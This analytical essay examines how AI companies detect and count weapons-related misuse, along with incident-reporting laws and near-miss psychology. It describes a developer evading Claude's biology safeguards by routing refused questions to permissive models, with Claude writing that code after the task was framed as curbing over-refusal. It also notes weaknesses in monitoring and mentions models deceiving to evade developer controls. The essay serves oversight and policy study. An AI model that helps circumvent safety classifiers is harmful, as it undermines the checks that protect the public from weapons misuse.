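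Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the family from several mental-health calls. They had also seized guns from the home at some point in the previous two years, but returned them after the owner petitioned. This police history and OpenAI's record of the conversations could each look inconclusive alone, but together they might have justified another visit or a decision to keep the guns.

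Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. O'Leary's letter does not include how many other people OpenAI banned for violent conversations that month, or what happened to them. The decision looks careless if there were three, but the reviewers had a much harder job if there were thousands and none of the others hurt anyone.

### False alarms and misses

O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users but gives no totals for flags, bans or referrals. The worked example here uses made-up figures to show how much depends on those missing numbers.

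Suppose an AI service has 500 million users, of whom 50 will commit a serious attack in the next year. Half of these 50 write something to the chatbot that a perfect observer would recognise as a warning. The company's software flags 80 percent of those 25 people and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else.

Human reviewers then decide whom to refer to the police. Under a strict rule, they refer 80 percent of the flagged attackers and 1 percent of the other flagged users. A looser rule raises these shares to 95 percent and 10 percent.

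| Group | Future attackers | Other users | Share who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the software | 20 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Referred under the strict rule | 16 | 500 | 1 in 32 |
| Referred under the looser rule | 19 | 5,000 | 1 in 264 |

A person referred under the strict rule is about 300,000 times as likely to attack as an average user. Even so, 31 of every 32 referrals are false alarms, because so few users are attackers.

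The strict rule misses 34 attackers. Of these, 25 wrote nothing revealing, just as many people who attacked public figures never threatened their targets. The software did not flag another five, and reviewers saw the last four but decided not to refer them. The Tumbler Ridge shooter belongs to this last group, which is the smallest but causes the most outrage because someone at the company had read the warning.

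Loosening the rule catches three of those four attackers. It also reports 4,500 more harmless people to the police, or 1,500 for each additional attacker. That may be worthwhile if the police can check their own records and rule most people out in a few minutes. It would be much harder to defend if each report led to armed officers at the door, or if people in distress stopped confiding in anyone because they feared being reported.

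These counts are a poor measure of danger. When the company loosens its rule, yearly referrals rise from 516 to 5,019, although the number of attackers has not changed. If the number of future attackers instead fell by 90 percent, from 50 to 5, the number of flagged accounts would fall only from 50,020 to 50,002, because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

The problem is worse for catastrophic weapons. Suppose one user every ten years is seriously planning a mass-casualty biological attack, and a specialised classifier has an 80 percent chance of catching that person. If the classifier also flags 500 innocent users a year, it will produce 5,000 false alarms per decade and catch 0.8 real plotters on average, or one for every 6,250 false alarms. The company would report hundreds of suspicious users every year whether or not the plotter existed. The Journal's "hundreds" are therefore consistent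 with there being no serious plotters or several.

A company could estimate its real false-alarm rate by finding out what flagged people go on to do, but it usually can't see what they do after it bans them. It may learn that it missed someone only when the person's name appears in the news. Regular follow-up with the police could help calibrate a system for detecting shootings, but not one for detecting engineered pandemics.

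### Testers who look like attackers

Some of the most alarming conversations come from people trying to prevent an attack. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He probes chatbots while posing as a crime writer, an ethicist, or a version of himself.

In 2023, Esvelt helped prepare a demonstration in which he asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. As a warning sign, this went well beyond a query, because it included partial acquisition of the materials. An observer who saw only the conversation and the materials would have had good reason for alarm.

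Official testers create the same problem. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, who ran a test in November 2026, needed to behave like ordinary users because a company that recognised them might treat them differently. Public concern about AI and weapons is also likely to attract more testers, journalists and curious people, so dangerous-looking queries could increase while the number of attackers stays the same.

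Companies could remove some of this noise by asking testers to disclose their accounts after a test has finished, then subtracting the known tests from their totals. Waiting until then would avoid identifying the testers in advance. Companies could also use the disclosed tests to measure how many dangerous-looking conversations their systems had caught, since the purpose of each conversation would be known, which is rarely true of real cases.

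### Accounts and people

Several people can share one account. The account behind the smallpox-family application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning it would count as one ban, even though only one customer had written the application and the others may have been using Claude for harmless purposes.

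In other cases, many accounts belong to one actor. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Depending on the counting method, this case could appear in a published total as nine dangerous accounts, one dangerous account or one dangerous group.

People may not know which company is handling their request. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had shown its customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them. If one of those customers had asked about a weapon, both companies might each have recorded a suspicious query. If Anthropic had banned the account that delivered it, the ban would have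 applied to Moonshot's relay and not to the customer.

Adding up different companies' figures would count some people twice and miss others. The companies also report on different activities. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm, including scams and surveillance as well as biology. It notes that Google published a threat tracker earlier in 2026 on distillation, the practice of training one AI model on another's outputs, and that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025. Distillation campaigns can involve millions of messages and would swamp the biological cases in any overall total of misuse.

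### Displacement between AI services

The first of Anthropic's biological cases involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. The platform's customers never entirely lost access to Claude.

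The developer then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The software included a test that failed if any of these questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

This could make a safeguard look far more successful than it is. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a platform sends Claude 1,000 dangerous requests a month, and Claude refuses 900 and answers 100. The developer then diverts 950 to another model, which answers 80 percent of them, or 760. Claude receives only 50 and answers 5. Anthropic would see dangerous requests to Claude fall by 95 percent, while the total answered by the two models has risen from 100 to 765.

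A safeguard can still be useful when it pushes a user to another model. The bird flu researcher ended up using Anthropic's weakest models, which cannot do expert-level biology, so the work continued but the classifier reduced the quality of the help. The benefit depends on how much more capable the blocked model is than the best alternative. If another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, blocking the user does little to reduce the help they can get.

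Some alternatives leave no record with any provider. Pearl points out that developers can distil advanced models into cheap ones that anyone can download, and that people know how to stop a downloaded model from refusing requests. Users in two of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases were also reducing their dependence on a single provider. A Chinese researcher ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and a weapons team in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. As such tools improve, the most careful users may be the first to disappear from the companies' data.

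Anthropic tries to limit the problem by sharing its findings with other AI companies. This helps if the next provider looks for the same people and is willing to ban them. To measure misuse, companies would also need to check whether a drop in one service's figures coincided with a rise in another's. They could do this by sharing totals for each kind of activity, without exchanging private conversations.

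### What providers can see

Despite these faults, AI companies can observe parts of a plot that governments usually learn about much later. The Yemeni team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to work out why. By asking for help, the team revealed the failure to a foreign company sooner than outsiders would usually learn of it.

In the toxin project for a national research programme, the scientist asked Claude to help keep the progress reports vague about which toxin and which viral proteins the work involved. Anthropic could therefore see what the reports were meant to leave out, which gave it more information than a foreign intelligence service would have had from the finished reports alone.

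Conversations can also contain details that most records of failed plots lack, such as what went wrong, what equipment the person has and what they might try next. People who want technical help have a reason to describe the problem honestly, even when they lie about why they want to solve it.

This kind of monitoring has drawbacks, because the same systems scan the questions of people who are researching a novel, worrying about their own thoughts or treating a patient. Companies also keep no content for some customers. They could monitor high-risk scientific work more closely than ordinary use, and Anthropic favours giving verified researchers special access to advanced biological capabilities. Special access would make the remaining requests easier to interpret, though a scientist with genuine credentials working for a weapons programme such as Biopreparat might pass the checks.

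### Observed use and the PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests a way to combine such evidence with other kinds. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers first ask whether an AI system could support a particular kind of misuse at all, usually by having testers try it. They then measure how well the system performs compared with alternatives such as a search engine. Finally, they use companies' monitoring, journalism and incident databases to check whether people misuse it this way in practice.

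For observed misuse, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking who is using the system, for what and how often. The answers can differ from what testers expected. In their hypothetical example, researchers worry that terrorists will ask a model to invent a chemical weapon, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. Pearl mentions a real case in which members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles to jump, and then used them in an attack.

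Anthropic's biological cases also fit this scheme. Anthropic found working scientists who wanted help with grant applications, data analysis and editing, whereas a tester might have looked for novices asking for a recipe. The cases are useful for deciding what to test next, but they reveal little about frequency because Anthropic chose the five for being notable. Goldstein and Sastry regard a single question from one terrorist as very different from dozens of groups that ask repeatedly and follow up in ways that suggest action offline. Recording follow-up questions would be more informative than only counting the people who had ever mentioned a weapon.

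They also warn of selection effects and, citing Baram, Vićić and Gartzke's research on cyberattacks, note that collecting more data does not necessarily remove them. A company could double its number of investigators and learn twice as much about careless users but nothing about careful ones. As of 2024, no independent body was checking whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Disclosed tests like those described above could provide such a check, at least for attackers who behave like the testers.

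Past use may also be a poor guide to future use. People who ignored earlier AI models may adopt a better one, and newer models may provide help with weapons that earlier ones could not. Anthropic had placed stronger safeguards on its most capable class of models. Almost all of the misuse in its September report involved models below that class, so the record mainly shows what people attempted with weaker systems.

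Goldstein and Sastry propose using each kind of evidence to correct the others. Anthropic has done something similar with conventional weapons. After finding that people were using Claude to develop missile and drone software, it introduced classifiers for such work and designed new tests of how well its models could do it. The tests showed consistent progress from one model to the next, which the number of banned accounts could not have shown.

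## How near misses are classified and judged

After the TWA crash near Washington in 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting mistakes like the one a United crew had made six weeks before the crash. But pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

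NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

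Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems rarely try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to report voluntarily. The two purposes may therefore need separate systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups likely to notice different problems, including dispatchers, technicians and its own employees.

NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports does not measure how often mistakes happen. Pilots have more reason to file when they think someone has noticed the error, so better detection by air traffic control would probably increase the number of reports even if pilots flew exactly as before.

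For some events, researchers can estimate the share that goes unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, so 1,000 reports would imply about 1,100 collisions. Unlike a bird strike, which often leaves a dent or remains, a misread chart may leave no trace.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no near-miss system for AI is widely used. It cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so automated monitoring is not a full substitute for such a system.

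Anyone copying the aviation model would have to decide who should get immunity for reporting. Unlike a plotter, an engineer whose safeguard let through a dangerous answer may have made an honest mistake, and immunity could encourage the engineer to report it. That immunity would need the FAA's exception for deliberate violations, or a company could knowingly release a faulty safeguard and escape punishment by reporting it.

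### Events without harm in AI rules

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply after harm occurs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

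- death or injury after someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

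New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. Under either law, if a model helped a terrorist but police arrested the terrorist before the attack, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

The EU AI Act similarly defines "serious incidents" as events that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

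Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They should also include data on near misses that may be connected to a serious incident, but they do not have to report a near miss on its own.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to incidents. Under these definitions, a foiled plot is normally a hazard. The OECD also runs a public monitor that uses AI to label news stories, but the labels do not always follow the definitions.

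One entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), is labelled an "incident" although it reports no attack. A second, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), covers tests by experts and the arrest of someone accused of planning an attack. The automated explanation for labelling the second entry an incident is partly that such use "could lead to significant harm", which is the definition of a hazard. The OECD does not treat these entries as its official views, but anyone using the monitor to count harmful events would count both.

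The AI Incident Database, a public register run by a non-profit organisation, deliberately includes alleged harm and near harm. *Incident 1625* concerns a man whom French investigators accuse of using ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious. *Incident 1490* concerns a 16-year-old in Israel who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before trying to stab a police officer. Public reports don't establish whether ChatGPT's answers helped him.

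The table shows how the different approaches would handle a foiled plot in which a chatbot gave useful help.

| Rule or register | Must harm have occurred? | Foiled plot with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except for deception by a model | Not reportable as a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act | Generally yes | Not normally a serious incident |
| OECD definitions | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | Hazard |
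| AI Incident Database | No | Included if editors accept it as near harm |
| Ortega's proposal | No | Reportable if it weakens the provider's safety case |

A researcher could therefore find no cases, one case or dozens in the same year, depending on which source they used.

### A stress test of escalation rules

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten cases. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

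1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Does the case need immediate escalation, for example because AI helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
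7. Has it caused irreversible harm that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Five cases qualified for escalation, including the mass production of sexualised deepfakes and a hacking campaign that used Claude. Two led to a lower-level alert. Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, OpenAI's failure to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets.

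The appendix gives a short reason for each decision. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the main suspect already had basic knowledge of toxicology. In the shooting case, AI was a possible way to detect the danger but not one of the causes. The military case fell under a legal exclusion.

Both the ricin plot and the missed warning failed the first criterion, causation. An assessor who answers "no" there never reaches the third criterion, which does not require confirmed harm, or the eighth, which exists specifically for near misses. Gomez and colleagues allow different levels of confidence about causation, so instead of discarding uncertain cases, they could put them on hold until investigators have examined the suspect's devices.

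The missed warning needs a different solution because it revealed a weakness in how a company handled a danger it had seen, even though better evidence might never show that ChatGPT caused the shooting. A nuclear regulator would similarly want to know about a broken alarm even if the alarm did not start the fire.

"Discard" meant only that a case needed no international response, not that Indian or Canadian authorities should have ignored it. The researchers also chose the ten test cases themselves, and other assessors might have answered some of the questions differently. Gomez and colleagues ran the cases through their own criteria rather than existing laws, so their criticism of those laws rests mainly on reading the wording.

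### The alleged ricin plot

In November 2025, the Gujarat Anti-Terrorism Squad arrested three men it accused of planning to poison large numbers of people with ricin for the Islamic State. The alleged weapon-maker was a 35-year-old from Hyderabad with a medical degree from China. By May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency had charged all three, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). That article does not mention AI.

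Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) states that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. Indago is a technology company, and its own AI tool drafted the report from news articles. Staff only formatted the text afterwards, and the whole process took less than two hours. Indago advises readers to verify critical details themselves.

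*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites Indago and describes the case as an early example of someone using AI to seek knowledge for a toxin plot. An analyst who found both publications might mistakenly count them as two separate sources on this point.

Even if the doctor did use ChatGPT, it may have made little difference, because Indago also reports that he received detailed instructions from a foreign handler. The case is a much weaker warning about AI if ChatGPT only repeated what a search engine would have found than if it corrected a mistake in the handler's instructions. Nobody has published the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

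The authorities apparently found the group through its links to propaganda channels and other intelligence, not through an AI company. The doctor's family had noticed frequent parcels and strange experiments at home, but he told them he was developing a valuable product. Investigators later examined his ChatGPT history for evidence about the plot.

It is also unclear how close the group was to an attack. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that police believed the doctor had begun production but were still trying to find out how pure the substance was and how he meant to use it. Indago states that he had not isolated the toxin or chosen a way to deliver it.

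Previous cases suggest the chance of mass casualties was low. Alexe cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the poison was crude. With 40 failures and no successes, the same calculation as for the purchase attempts puts the chance per case below about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That limit would no longer apply if a new tool enabled plotters to purify the poison.

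### Proposals for earlier reporting

Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. They base this on World Health Organization rules that require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza.

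Whether a chatbot has helped with a weapon is a matter of degree, unlike a case of smallpox, which a laboratory can confirm. A reporting rule that covered every accurate answer about a poison might bring regulators hundreds of reports about curious users, while one that covered only complete instructions could miss someone who asked for each part separately. Regulators would need worked examples of what counts, and would have to update them as models improved.

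Companies also have weak incentives to look for problems with their own products. Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting for this reason, and because the developer often has the only early evidence. But a law that punishes companies for what they find could encourage them to search less thoroughly. Aviation protects reports and handles enforcement separately. The same approach could help here, provided that someone also tests whether companies are looking for problems.

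Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, supported a broader system for reporting harm after an AI model's release. They argued that existing regulators could handle some of the problems it revealed without new AI-specific powers. A health regulator might already be able to act on dangerous medical advice, for example, but it is less obvious which agency should receive a report about a suspicious virology project.

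Another proposal is to pool small incidents that share a root cause. European financial rules already require banks to do this with related computer failures. In the stress test, deepfakes qualified for escalation only as a group. Thousands of users had made them with the same feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour.

Pooling reports could also reveal weaknesses in safeguards against weapons. If six AI companies each see one user get past a filter with the same trick, none of them may consider it serious, but together they have evidence that the trick works on six products. The companies would need to share enough detail to recognise that the trick is the same.

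Ortega's proposal for threats to national security is stricter. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to support each claim in its written safety case with evidence. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened one of those claims. A government agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

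This connects a near miss to a particular barrier. If the company had claimed that its model could not help a novice make a toxin, one detailed answer to a novice would be reportable even if the user did nothing with it. But the company writes the claims. A vague case would be hard to contradict, and any case would omit attack paths that nobody had considered, as a nuclear event tree would. The agency would therefore need to review the case before release, not just wait for reports.

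### Correcting incident counts

Better reporting rules would still give analysts only counts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate risk from such counts using methods from disease surveillance. They corrected for reporting delays, how widely people used the technology, and surges in media attention.

They tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and disclose how many miles their cars drive. For comparison, they used the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories. It contained 75 relevant incidents from 2014 to early 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days.

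The news-based record was a very poor guide to collisions. The monthly correlation between the two sources was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase was the same in both sources in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

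Severity probably explains part of the mismatch, because journalists cover deaths but not scraped bumpers. The database might therefore still be useful for studying serious crashes, but it could not show whether collisions in general were becoming more common.

The mileage figures show why incident counts need to be adjusted for exposure. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the news was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The decline was too uncertain to rule out chance, but the raw count alone could not have suggested it.

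There is no measure of deepfake use comparable to miles driven for cars, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects among programmers. After this correction, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result was similar under different statistical settings, but nobody has an independent record of deepfakes to check it against. Popularity among programmers may also be a poor measure of how many people use the software to deceive someone.

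Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should make the final judgement, using the statistics as one source among several. They read the reports on self-driving cars and identified when major companies entered and left California, but they did not test whether an independent panel would reach the same answer.

Misuse has no equivalent of California's collision reports and mileage figures, but analysts could at least partly correct for delays in cases becoming public. In the Israeli stabbing case, the alleged use of ChatGPT became public about 11 weeks after the attack. If past records showed that 40 percent of such cases became public within three months, an analyst who knew of four from the latest quarter could estimate that there had been ten. The estimate would still leave out cases that never become public.

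### How people judge a narrow escape

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a correctly recorded near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked business students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to evaluate Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. To save time, Chris had skipped a peer review and not investigated a possible design flaw.

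Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of its chance alignment with the sun. A third group read that the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure, although Chris had made the same decisions in all three versions.

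In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that a near miss can make a risk feel smaller even when people's estimate of its probability has not changed.

This is sometimes rational. If nobody knows how strong a rover is, surviving several storms is evidence that it is fairly strong. But it is a mistake to treat luck as evidence of strength, or to relax when reliable information about the risk has not changed.

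A near miss can make people more or less cautious depending on how it is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People chose less protection when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more when the description made clear that a disaster had almost happened. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of experience with the hazards.

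Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and from hypothetical decisions, so the size of the effect in a real security agency is uncertain. The broader tendency to judge decisions by their results has better independent support. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical and gambling decisions, and other researchers replicated their first experiment in 2023 with nearly 700 Americans.

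Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same problem outside the laboratory in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline's accident record with its own earlier experience. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger. The study cannot prove that the obvious near misses caused the improvement, but its results are consistent with the experiments.

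Security agencies could make the same mistake. They will notice a foiled plot with guns and a named target, but they may overlook a supplier that ships a dangerous order to someone who never uses it. The shipment could reveal a more serious weakness, since the supplier's checks failed completely.

### Two readings of a foiled plot

Officials often have reasons to present a foiled plot both as a grave threat and as proof that their defences work. Indago similarly describes the ricin plot as "aspirational but dangerously close to becoming operational". The two descriptions could lead to opposite decisions about how much protection to buy.

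Whether a near miss is good or bad news depends partly on what people were unsure about beforehand. Suppose a country's police are known to stop nine plots in ten, but one plot per decade and five per decade are equally likely. If the police then foil a plot within a year, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50 to about 81 percent. The foiled plot is bad news in this case because it raises the expected number of successful attacks per decade from 0.3 to 0.42.

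Now suppose we know there are five plots per decade, but not whether the police stop nine in ten or five in ten. When they stop the next one, the chance that they stop nine in ten rises from 50 to 64 percent. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 1.5 to 1.2 per decade, so in this case the foiled plot is evidence of lower risk.

Both the number of plots and the strength of the defences are uncertain, so investigators need to establish why a plot failed. If the police had an informant in the group, the case is evidence that informants work. If an officer happened to stop the plotters' car for speeding, the case is still evidence that people are plotting, but it gives little reason to think the police would catch the next group.

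The ricin case may have involved two barriers, since the police had intelligence on the group and the doctor had not isolated the toxin. The plot would probably have failed even without the arrests if he was incapable of isolating it, but if he was a few weeks from succeeding, the police were the only barrier. Testing the seized material and closely reading his ChatGPT history could help determine how close he was, and would be more useful than adding another case to a database.
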